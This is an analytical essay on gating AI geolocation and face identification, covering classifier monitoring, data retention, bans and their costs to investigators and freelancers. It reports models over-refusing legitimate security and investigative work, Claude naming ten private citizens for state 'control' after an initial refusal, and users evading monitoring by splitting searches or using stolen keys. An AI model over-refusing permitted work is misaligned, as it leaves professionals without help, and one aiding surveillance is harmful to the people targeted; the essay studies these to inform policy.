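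An exception for public figures would be convenient for people captioning photos of presidents, but it would be hard to apply because a model can't tell whether a face belongs to a public figure until it has a guess about whose face it is. In 2023, GPT-4's inability to recognise most private people partly limited this problem, but an agent that can use a face search engine doesn't have that limit. The model may also misidentify a private person who looks like a politician as that politician.

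Fame is also a poor measure of the power or responsibility that investigators look for. An exception based on fame could allow the AI to name a film star's teenage daughter who has a Wikipedia page, but not the commander of a small militia who doesn't. Visible signs of a role, such as a uniform, a rank badge or a weapon pointed at a prisoner, would be better grounds for an exception. But conscripts who have done nothing wrong also wear uniforms, so the exception should depend on what the footage shows a person doing and not just on what they are wearing.

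A narrower rule would ban naming strangers but let users compare two photos they already have, as Kyle Quinn's defenders might have wanted to do. But a user could then compare one stranger's face with a thousand staff portraits, one pair at a time, until the model found a match. Each request would look like the one that might have cleared Quinn, so the face search could be detected only from the number of requests.

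## Watching how the capability is used after access is given

A developer can notice a face search split into a thousand comparisons only if it keeps a record of earlier requests and looks at them together. Developers already monitor their models this way for other kinds of misuse. Monitoring this way doesn't require anyone to decide in advance who deserves access, but the developer has to store what users type, and the model has usually answered several requests before the developer notices a pattern.

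### From a flagged request to a ban

Monitoring starts with classifiers, which are models that label each exchange by whether it seems to break a rule. Anthropic uses versions of Claude for this, each set up to recognise particular violations during the conversation. Running a large model over every exchange would take a lot of compute, so Anthropic has developed a two-stage system. A classifier that needs little compute screens every exchange, and a more accurate one checks only those the first has flagged. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

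Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million exchanges a day include 100 in which someone is tracking people in order to harm them. A classifier that uses little compute flags 90 of these and 2% of the rest, or about 20,000 harmless exchanges. A more accurate classifier then checks the flagged exchanges and keeps 81 of the 90 harmful ones and 1% of the harmless ones, or about 200. Staff read about 280 exchanges instead of about 20,000, but only 29% of the 280 are harmful. Many of the other 200 will probably come from people whose work resembles surveillance, including investigators.

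The next step is to combine signals from the same account. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that the company stores conversations with its most capable models because some misuse becomes detectable only across many requests. Staff can then investigate an account that still looks suspicious and check whether other accounts belong to the same group. Depending on what they find, the developer can warn the user, switch off a tool or ban the account.

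An account's history can show that someone has asked about hundreds of people, keeps asking about one person, or is building software to follow a group. In a case from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, a local Chinese state security bureau asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Someone planning to join the march might ask the same thing, but the bureau was also using Claude to profile overseas activists and write daily briefings on dissidents, which suggests it wanted the details for surveillance.

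All this assumes that each account has one user. The same threat report describes a French-speaking activist who worked for a month through access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so their requests were mixed with those of the keys' owners. The activist built a search engine over tens of millions of rows of leaked and stolen data and published it so that anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a political movement.

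### The surveillance cases

Anthropic disrupted the surveillance cases between January and July 2026. The table lists most of them. The descriptions of users are Anthropic's own assessments, some made with low or medium confidence.

| Users | What they used Claude for | Reported scale |
|---|---|---|
| A group linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor | Sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, social group and politics | Batches of about 25 posts |
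| A possible contractor for Chinese state security | Profiling and trying to recruit people with access to Uyghur units in the Syrian army | Over 100 WhatsApp groups |
| A Chinese religious affairs intelligence office | Dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Thousands of investigations a month |
| Users linked to Chinese municipal police and state security | Reports on petitioners, rights defenders and dissidents abroad | Ten private citizens named in answer to one prompt |
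| A probable contractor for Chinese officials | Briefings that scored articles and posts by political sensitivity | 15 to 30 or more articles a day |
| Two units tied to Iranian security agencies | Software for collecting identities and managing case files, and analysis of opposition networks | 39 accounts picked out using 155,216 tweets |
| An Iran-linked user | Automated profiles of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | Hundreds of people |
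| A consultant to Mali's state intelligence service | Designing a system to intercept phone traffic and write dossiers | About 25 million SIM cards |

Anthropic banned the accounts in these cases, including 16 belonging to the two Iranian units, and says it shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It does not say how it first learned of them, though it does for some of its other cases. A tip from investigators at the All Eyes on Wagner project led it to a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic, and a tip from OpenAI led it to one in Kenya. Its findings about S2T also matched a 2023 investigation by the journalism network Forbidden Stories, based on a leaked company brochure. Developers may therefore depend on the kind of investigative work that a badly designed access gate would block.

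In these cases, the safeguards also worked unevenly before the bans. Claude refused to write one weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese government's term for suppressing unrest. When the user asked again, Claude produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean intercepting their petitions, summoning them for questioning or watching their movements. In another Chinese case, Claude complied across many sessions without intervention. It refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling but helped with much of their surveillance software.

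Software is hard to judge because most of the work looks the same whatever the product is for. The Malian consultant used Claude to do the work of an engineering team, and did not give it the dossiers to analyse. Much of the code for storing and searching phone records would suit an ordinary telecoms company. But some requests stood out. For example, the consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number. A classifier that recognises requests like that might be more useful than one that counts how many database queries a user has written.

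OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a similar request. Users whose vocabulary suggested ties to China's public security system asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and send out alerts. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but did not suggest how to collect it. OpenAI banned the accounts.

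None of the surveillance cases involves a stalker. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical, so the absence of stalkers doesn't mean they are rare among its users. They may be harder to detect than the state users, many of whom wrote in official templates. One state user mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state. A man looking for his former partner has no reason to give such clues.

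It is unclear whether Anthropic's newest classifiers would have stopped these users. On the day it published the threat report, its researchers wrote that their capability tests showed the need for measures "like the new classifiers we have implemented to block such misuse", referring to both surveillance and weapons development. But their conclusion mentions only classifiers for weapons development, and the threat report describes a new set for weapons and high-yield explosives. Anthropic calls the weapons classifiers "imperfect" and gives no error rates. It says it has improved its detection of surveillance, but not by how much. Outsiders therefore can't tell what share of surveillance its systems catch, or how often they flag a newsroom by mistake.

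### What a ban achieves

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that the company has seen users move to open-source models after its safeguards or bans made Claude too inconvenient, but he didn't say how many.

Mali is a weaker example of this than it may appear, because its platform already ran on local models and the agency did not have to replace Claude. The ban stopped the consultant from using Claude for further development but, as The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes, left the deployed system unaffected. The timing of a ban matters a great deal. Anthropic caught the S2T platform at the pilot stage and found no evidence that anyone had used the vendor's later stages, such as breaking into devices, against real targets.

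The best-documented case of a banned user returning comes from biology. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days under new identities and later routed the platform's biology questions to more permissive models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that a banned influence operation, probably Russian, also returned and used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed meant for other companies' video models.

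A ban that interrupts surveillance only briefly may not achieve much. If a surveillance office completes 3,000 investigations a month and needs five days to get new accounts, a ban prevents about 500 investigations, and the office may catch up later. Such users would lose some quality by switching to an open-weight model, but probably not a lot. All of Anthropic's surveillance cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its most capable ones, and in Anthropic's own tests the open-weight Kimi K3 was about as good as Sonnet 5 at locating people from their tweets.

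Bans must still hinder these users, because many go to considerable trouble to use American models. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for "cyber special operations" emphasises Chinese open-weight models that officials can run locally. The two Chinese networks it banned in June used ChatGPT anyway, through VPNs, and OpenAI could not determine why.

A ban also stops the developer from seeing what the user is doing. While a security bureau uses Claude, Anthropic can learn whom it is targeting, warn other companies and improve its classifiers. Once the bureau runs its own model, no developer can observe it. A developer should therefore learn as much as it can before it acts, and share what it learns, but it shouldn't leave an account open while the account is producing lists of people to interrogate. Both companies' reports describe targeting of the network of Li Ying, a prominent Chinese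 dissident known as "Teacher Li".

A ban is weak against the soldier's former partner for a different reason. He needs only one correct answer, and a ban imposed afterward doesn't take the address away from him. It could stop him from finding the soldier again after a move, since he has probably never heard of open-weight models and might not find a replacement. Monitoring therefore works best against long-running operations, whose operators are also the most able to switch to another model.

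### Stored conversations and confidential sources

Suppose the freelance reporter has been writing to the exiled soldier and pastes his messages into a model to check the dates and places he gave. The developer now holds his words, his photo and the name on her account, though she may have promised him that nobody would learn they had spoken.

A shield law might let a reporter refuse in court to name a soldier who is her source. But someone could demand her conversation with the model from the developer, which has made no promise to the soldier and may not be protected by the law. She might not hear about the demand in time to object. A reporter who fears this may leave out details the model needs to help her, or not use it at all.

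Developers used to offer business customers zero data retention, which means storing no prompts or answers after processing a request. Nobody can then review those exchanges later. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the safety systems compatible with such agreements judge each interaction separately, so they can't detect a risk that appears only across several. The covert biology platform used a zero-retention service to hide what its customers were asking.

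#### Short retention

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. It now keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days and then deletes them automatically, unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrides zero-retention agreements that businesses had negotiated. Individual subscribers, who presumably include most freelancers, never had such agreements.

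Deleting conversations after a month limits how much a legal demand can obtain, but if a reporter works on a story for a year, the last month's conversations are always on file. A bigger problem is that Anthropic may keep her conversations for longer if a classifier wrongly flags her research as surveillance and staff open an investigation, so a false alarm can put her source at greater risk. Anthropic also shares intelligence about surveillance with authorities in some cases, and a reporter who investigates a government would not want that government to receive her name.

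According to Forrester, Anthropic says it records every time staff view the stored data and doesn't train new models on it. These rules offer some protection against employees looking at the data out of curiosity, but not against a court order.

Short retention also weakens monitoring. If a stalker searches for the same woman every six weeks and records are deleted sooner than that, the record never contains two of his searches at once, unless the developer has kept a note of the earlier ones.

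A newsroom with a zero-retention agreement can keep it by using a model that the retention rule doesn't cover, such as Anthropic's Opus 5. In the company's photo test, Opus 5 placed only somewhat fewer pictures within a kilometre of their true location than Mythos 5, which is available only to approved partners. For now, a newsroom gives up fairly little accuracy on this task by keeping its work confidential. It will give up more if developers extend retention rules to more models.

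#### Storage under the customer's control

Another approach is to keep the record but let the customer hold it. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combine automated monitoring with the option to store the monitored data in cloud storage the customer controls. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that customers can also choose to hold the encryption keys, to have all review done by machines, or both. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for the storage. Eligible businesses can use zero retention with the Fable models until the new system reaches them.

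OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that it looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, without the prompts or answers. The data stays either on the customer's own systems or with OpenAI under keys the customer controls. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, customers who want to combine the system with zero retention must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements.

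For a newspaper, this is an improvement. Anyone who wants the conversations would have to ask the newspaper, which has lawyers and may be able to invoke a shield law. But the newspaper still has a record that wouldn't exist under plain zero retention, and somebody could seize or steal it.

A developer loses context when its staff can't read users' conversations. Suppose a newsroom spends a week screening 5,000 accounts that spread a false story, and the system flags the newsroom for possible large-scale profiling. Without the conversations, OpenAI's staff can't see that the accounts belong to a propaganda network and not to dissidents. They would have to ask the newsroom, which might reasonably refuse to describe an unpublished investigation, but a security contractor could use the same excuse. Fully automated review has a similar weakness, because no person looks at the material before the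 system classifies it as a violation.

These systems are also designed for organisations. Freelancers with ordinary subscriptions and most volunteers can't easily set up their own encrypted storage. A press freedom group that vouched for reporters could also run an account for them and hold the records, but it would then have to guard their sources' messages as well as their names.

### Does volume separate the uses?

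Counting how many people a user searches for takes few resources and requires storing less text than most other checks. An example with invented numbers shows what such a count can and can't do.

| Users | Number of users | People each one looks for | People looked for in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalkers | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Newsrooms and human rights groups | 20 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Security services | 5 | 20,000 | 100,000 |

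A rule that flags anyone who looks for more than 100 people would catch all five security services and none of the stalkers. It would miss 99.5% of the harmful users, but the users it caught would account for 99% of the people in danger. It would also flag every newsroom, so four out of five flagged accounts would be legitimate. Raising the limit to 10,000 would clear the newsrooms, but only because the numbers in this example separate the two groups so neatly. A security service could also split its work among several accounts, as the operator of a fake-news network in Bangladesh did with 29 accounts.

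The real cases vary too much for any single limit to work. One Iranian organisation claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 people in a year, but the Chinese list for "control" had ten names. The contractor who wrote briefings on dissidents processed a few dozen articles a day, fewer than many press officers read. Large inputs can also lead to small outputs. The Iranian analysis covered 155,216 tweets and ended with 39 accounts, and a researcher studying a disinformation campaign might well report similar figures.

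A stalker is most likely to search for one person repeatedly. But reporters also search for the same person over months, and families search repeatedly for missing relatives, as Sunil Tripathi's would have done. The pattern also appears late, since a stalker who finds his victim on the first search has no need to search again.

A developer may learn more from what users record about each person than from how many people they look up. The Chinese religious affairs office used a template with a field for exploitable leverage over each target. The user who tried to recruit people in Syria looked for signs of money trouble and for relatives still in Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities could reach them. An investigator may have good reason to map an official's relatives, for instance to trace hidden property, but seldom needs to know which of them could be threatened. Who the targets are also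 matters under Anthropic's policy, which forbids building dossiers on activists, journalists and political dissidents.

Search volume is more useful when the developer can compare it with an expected level. The Evansville officer's searches stood out because his department knew roughly how much casework he had. A newsroom with verified access could likewise tell the developer that it expects to screen about 5,000 accounts in March, without saying whose. The developer could then ignore the expected traffic and look into a sudden search for one person's home address in June. The reporter might be looking for a former partner or researching a new story.

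## What the restrictions cost accountability work

If a developer wrongly suspends a reporter's account, the reporter can still compare her photo with satellite maps by hand. How much she loses depends on how much of the work the model was doing, and on whether she has the time, money or colleagues to do that work without it.

### How much investigators use these models

BECID, a Baltic centre that works on disinformation, surveyed journalists about their tools over three days in May 2026. According to BECID's *AI and OSINT Tool Use Among Journalists* (2026), the journalists used ChatGPT, Claude and similar models mainly to read large sets of documents, transcribe, translate and do background research. For open-source investigation, they mostly named other tools, such as Google Earth, PimEyes and public registries. They mentioned reverse image search more consistently than any other technique,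 and geolocation was among the skills they most wanted to learn.

BECID gives no sample size or percentages, so the survey shows what some journalists do with models but not how common those uses are. *Journalists using AI to save time but don't want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) describes a survey of nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets by Cision, which sells public relations software. *Shrinking Newsrooms Push Journalists Deeper Into AI Adoption* (RBR, 2026) reports that the share who used no AI tools fell from 33% in 2025 to 21% in 2026, and that 43% used AI for research and fact-checking. But the survey covered journalists of all kinds, and "research" could mean anything from looking up a date to locating an airstrike.

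Eliot Higgins, who founded Bellingcat, said in April 2025 that models had improved dramatically at working out where and when a picture was taken. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2025), he compared the change to swapping a hand whisk for an electric one, "just the same job done quicker", and added that investigators still have to check the result. If he is right, Bellingcat could still do this work without the models, but it would take longer. A beginner might not be able to locate a photo at all without one.

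Investigators still have to check a model's answers by hand because models make mistakes. Staff at WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video, describe their tests in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt*. ChatGPT suggested border crossings as the location of an AI-generated "Gaza border" video but did not identify the video as fake. Gemini correctly placed a photo of a missile strike in Kyiv, but when the user said it might show the Los Angeles fires, Gemini's next answer supported that location with invented details. Even so, checking one street is much quicker than searching a whole country for it, so a refusal could add days to an investigation.

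There is little evidence of how often models refuse investigators. BECID's report doesn't mention refusals, perhaps because nobody had met one or because nobody asked. One model rejected four photos in Bellingcat's October test, but perhaps only because it couldn't locate them. Claude Sonnet 4's excessive caution in the VLM-GeoPrivacy benchmark is clearer evidence, but that model is older, and few of the photos resembled an investigator's material. Cybersecurity and satellite imagery give a better idea of what happens when companies restrict a tool that professionals already depend on.

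### Blocked security researchers

In April 2026, security researchers found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had begun to refuse tasks it had done days earlier. PiunikaWeb reported that after one flagged message, Claude could refuse even simple follow-ups, so the researcher had to start again. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge of false alarms after that model's release. The complaints continued in June, when Anthropic released Fable. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti of IBM, who said the model rejected anything remotely related to security, even "innocuous tasks like reading a blog post."

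At least two researchers regained access quickly by joining Anthropic's verification programme. Helton (2026), in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, had asked Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in new configuration options for git, a tool that programmers use to track changes. Claude refused, he applied, and Anthropic approved him a few days later. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. These two cases don't show how often applications are approved, and Anthropic is currently missing its two-week target for its middle tier.

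The safeguards blocked a harmless question from Helton, then failed to stop him from getting Claude to write ransomware, which his approval didn't cover. He considered the vetting not very robust.

Tim Becker, one of the blocked researchers, is probably right that much of the burden falls on honest users, since they are the ones who stop to fill in a form. But he also argued that the blocks mostly affect defenders because real attackers run their own models. That is too strong, because the surveillance offices that Anthropic banned could have run their own models but used Claude.

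Investigators would be worse off than security researchers if developers began to refuse requests to locate people. Anthropic lets independent researchers and bug bounty hunters apply to its lowest tier, but a freelance reporter has no equivalent programme. Anthropic also leaves some security work open to everyone, such as finding vulnerabilities in your own source code. The equivalent for photos would be locating your own holiday snapshots, but a model can't verify that the photos are yours.

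### When the satellite images stopped

Satellite imagery is a closer comparison because the same investigators use it and the restriction was meant to protect people from being found. On 28 February 2026, the day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 175 people. Several news organisations used satellite images and videos to show that the missile was probably American. A US military investigation later reached the same conclusion, according to news reports cited in GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

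Much of that imagery came from Planet Labs, whose satellites can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that on 6 March Planet held back new images of the Gulf and nearby conflict zones for four days. Within a week the company had extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran, and on 4 April it made the hold indefinite.

Planet first said the delay was its own decision, made after consulting experts inside and outside government. It wanted to stop hostile forces from using its images to target allied troops and civilians, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). In April it cited a request from the US government to all imagery providers. Planet would still release some pictures case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its competitor Vantor, formerly Maxar, said the government had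 not contacted it, according to Shakil's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026). Vantor said it was applying a long-standing policy of limiting who can order or buy images of places where allied forces are operating.

Investigators found substitutes. Bellingcat mapped damage using free radar data from a European satellite, and others bought pictures from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Another substitute came from Iran, whose state-affiliated media had published satellite images of American bases. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) reports that The Washington Post located 128 of these images and checked 109 of them against free European ones. The Post counted at least 228 damaged buildings, radars and other items across 15 American bases, far more than the US government had acknowledged.

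Investigators and reporters mainly lost speed and certainty. Carlos Gonzalez, Bellingcat's head of research, told the journalism site Storybench (in an article republished by GIJN) that without recent images his team had to qualify its findings more carefully. The investigator Benjamin Strick told CJR that the blackout removed independent checks in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, when people are still arguing over what happened. Abdel-Ghani (2026) notes in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that coarser images also make it hard to identify what kind of building a strike destroyed, or with what weapon. Reporters told CJR about several stories they would have done with Planet's images, including some on damage to American equipment.

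The restrictions probably didn't protect many troops. In May, CJR found no evidence that Iran had used images from any American company, and Iran had its own satellite. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese ones, quickly offered pictures of the same places, according to Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026).

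Sam Lair, who researches weapons proliferation, thought a two-week delay would have been enough to prevent targeting. That makes sense for troops and vehicles, which move, but it wouldn't help the exiled soldier, whose address would be the same two weeks later.

The restrictions also went beyond their stated reason, covering Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as the areas around American bases. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) announced in July that Planet had restored its Middle East imagery, but Militarnyi described the restoration in November as only partial. American rules require government limits on satellite images to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". But the government never formally used its power to order a blackout. Planet agreed to a government request, so the company decided how narrow the restriction would be. An AI developer that restricts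 its own model also makes that decision itself.

### Who can manage without a model

The argument that restrictions barely hinder accountability work depends on substitutes like these. Investigators located photos by hand for years before models could help, and some of the people best at it still beat most models. Open-weight models are also fairly close behind closed ones at placing a photo within a kilometre. The newsletter Indicator predicts that "persistent investigators will always find a way", and the Post's count of damaged structures is good evidence for this.

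But the Post put four reporters on that story and had older Planet images to compare with Iran's. Emily Tripp, who directs the conflict watchdog Airwars, worries that investigators now need expensive commercial imagery for powerful people to believe them. Similarly, the WITNESS staff expect AI to help well-resourced investigators while people documenting abuses in their own communities fall further behind. They also note that models are less reliable in the Global South, where there is less data to train them on. People there may therefore get less help from a model and have fewer alternatives when it refuses.

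Refusals can delay freelancers much more than newsroom teams. In a hypothetical case where a refusal adds six hours of manual searching per photo, a story with 20 photos takes an extra 120 hours. A team of five can do that in three working days, but a freelancer needs three weeks, probably unpaid, and by then another outlet may have published.

Open-weight models only partly solve this. A newsroom with technical staff can run a large one itself, but a reporter with an ordinary laptop would usually have to pay a hosting company, which means sending her source's photo to another firm.

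Restrictions could leave the total amount of accountability work almost unchanged and still end most of the work that freelancers and volunteers do. Counting published investigations wouldn't reveal this loss, because the count would miss the investigations that people gave up on.

### The four requesters

The table below shows how results would differ for the four people who uploaded the exiled soldier's photo under each kind of gate. With the identity gate, the AI names the street only for verified organisations, which can include governments, as in OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes. With the purpose gate, it names the street for anyone who claims to be investigating abuses. With the content gate, it gives only the country for any photo of a home. With monitoring, it answers everyone, and their accounts are reviewed afterwards.

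| Requester | Identity | Purpose | Content | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War-crimes researcher | Served if her group has a credential, otherwise wrongly blocked | Served | Served, because she needs only the country | Served, though a large project may get her wrongly blocked later |
| Freelance reporter | Wrongly blocked if no newsroom vouches for her | Served | Wrongly blocked if she needs more than the country to check his account | Served, but the developer stores what she pastes in |
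| Former partner | Blocked | Wrongly served if he lies | Blocked, unless the country is news to him | Wrongly served, because he needs only one answer |
| Security officer | Wrongly served as a government user | Wrongly served if he lies | Wrongly served if he doesn't know the country | Wrongly served until someone notices a pattern |

The officer can get something useful from every gate. Excluding governments from the identity gate would help, but he could still apply through a research institute set up for the purpose. The gates that do most to stop the former partner are also the most likely to block the reporter.

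### Combining gates

Requiring users to pass several gates sounds safer than relying on one, but it adds false refusals. Take the invented error rates from earlier for a credential check and for a gate that answers anyone who claims to be a journalist. If holding a credential and making the claim are independent, the two gates combine like this:

| Who gets an answer | Legitimate users blocked | Harmful users answered | Sum of the two rates |
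|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone with a credential | 50% | 5% | 0.55 |
| Anyone who claims to be a journalist | 10% | 60% | 0.70 |
| Only people with both | 55% | 3% | 0.58 |
| Anyone with either | 5% | 62% | 0.67 |

Neither combination has a lower total than the credential alone. A developer might prefer to require both if it considered harmful answers much worse than false refusals. But if 9,800 of 10,000 users are honest, adding the question to the credential check blocks another 490 honest users to stop four harmful ones. Even that is optimistic, because anyone willing to get a credential dishonestly will also lie about being a journalist, so the question would stop nobody new.

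Restrictions work better together if each one controls a different level of detail. A model could name the country for anyone who uploads a photo of a home, but name the street only for verified users who explain why they need it. The developer could then monitor verified accounts for searches that don't fit their stated work. A researcher who needs only the country would get her answer without any paperwork. A former partner trying to find someone's home would not get the street from this model unless he passed verification, though he could still try another model.

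A reporter who needs the street but can't get a credential would still be blocked, and the officer could still learn the country from an anonymous account. If his service also controls a verified organisation, he could get the street too, and monitoring might not catch him until after he has received that first answer.

The developer could also withhold the country from anonymous users. That would better protect the soldier from the officer, but a researcher without a credential at a small group would no longer learn whether the soldier got out. The officer and the researcher upload the same photo from an unverified account and can give the same reason, so the developer has to choose between telling the officer and refusing the researcher.

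### Ways to reduce the cost

#### Access through institutions

Reporters without credentials could get access through a newsroom or university that answers for the people who use it. If a member misused the model, the institution would have to investigate or lose its access. That would give it a strong reason to supervise its members, but also a reason to turn away volunteers it doesn't know well.

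Satellite companies have tried a simpler approach in which they choose what journalists receive. Maxar's News Bureau distributed more than 400 high-resolution images of the conflict in Ukraine, according to GIJN. After the attack on Iran, the company, now called Vantor, gave the media some images of the region. These mostly showed damage to Iranian sites, so they were little help in checking the Pentagon's claims about its own bases, and the releases from the Gulf soon stopped. A developer that approved investigations one at a time would have the same power over which stories reporters could check, so it would be better for the institution to decide.

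Common Space, a non-profit, wants to avoid depending on such companies by launching its own satellite for journalists and aid groups. It still has to raise the money and find a country outside American control to operate from. Newsrooms could avoid depending on AI developers far more cheaply by jointly running an open-weight model on their own servers. They would give up some accuracy, but they could set their own rules and admit freelancers, and no developer would hold their sources' messages. They would also have to screen applicants for access to keep out stalkers and officers.

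#### Appeals

An appeal can correct a false refusal. Anthropic (2026) gives approved security users a form for disputing a block, and its staff review the disputes. A reporter investigating a strike would often need a reply the same day, because people quickly come to believe the first accounts. She would also have to describe her story to a company employee, and she may have promised her source not to tell anyone.

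Anthropic's appeal form is for people it has already approved, but restrictions are most likely to block unverified users by mistake. Opening appeals to unverified users would also give a former partner trying to locate someone a second chance to invent a reason. So appeals would probably save few urgent stories, but they could show a developer which kinds of legitimate request its classifier keeps blocking.

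#### Published refusal rates

Developers could also publish how often they block legitimate work. OpenAI says its cybersecurity safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research, but it expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. That small portion could still include much of the researchers' work. If a model handles a million requests a day, 2,000 of them from investigators, and wrongly blocks 1,000 of those, it has blocked 0.1% of its traffic but half of the investigators' requests.

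A developer can't calculate from its logs how often its model refuses honest users, because it doesn't know which blocked users were honest. It could instead ask investigators to write test requests based on real cases, such as locating an execution site or tracing the owner of a smuggling ship, and publish the share its model refuses. Running the test from both verified and unverified accounts would show how much the outcome depends on institutional backing. The developer would need to keep some of the cases secret, because a model trained on them could pass the test without becoming more useful to real investigators.

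#### Limits on home addresses

The narrowest remedy is to restrict only the most harmful answers, such as a private person's current home address. The model would still locate airstrikes, convoys and protests for anyone who asked. Of the four requesters, this would restrict the former partner most and wouldn't affect the researcher. The officer could still learn the country from the model but would have to find the house another way.

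Such a rule would block some important work. An investigator may need to find the exact house where soldiers beat a prisoner, even if a family has since moved back in. The analysts who traced the smuggling ship began to suspect that its registered owner was a victim when they saw his one-room house. Cases like these are rare enough that an institution could review each one, though it couldn't review every photo of a street.

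The rule would work best if it applied to every private home, not only to the homes of people who seem to be in danger. If a model refused only for people who appeared to be in hiding, the officer could infer from a refusal that he had found the right man. Blurred maps create a similar problem. As Strick put it, "Blurring removes information, but it also creates it". Indicator gives the example of Kuwait, where Apple blurs some water towers and power stations that Google leaves visible.

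People can also be found away from home. A stalker who learns which beach his victim visits every weekend can find her without knowing where she lives.
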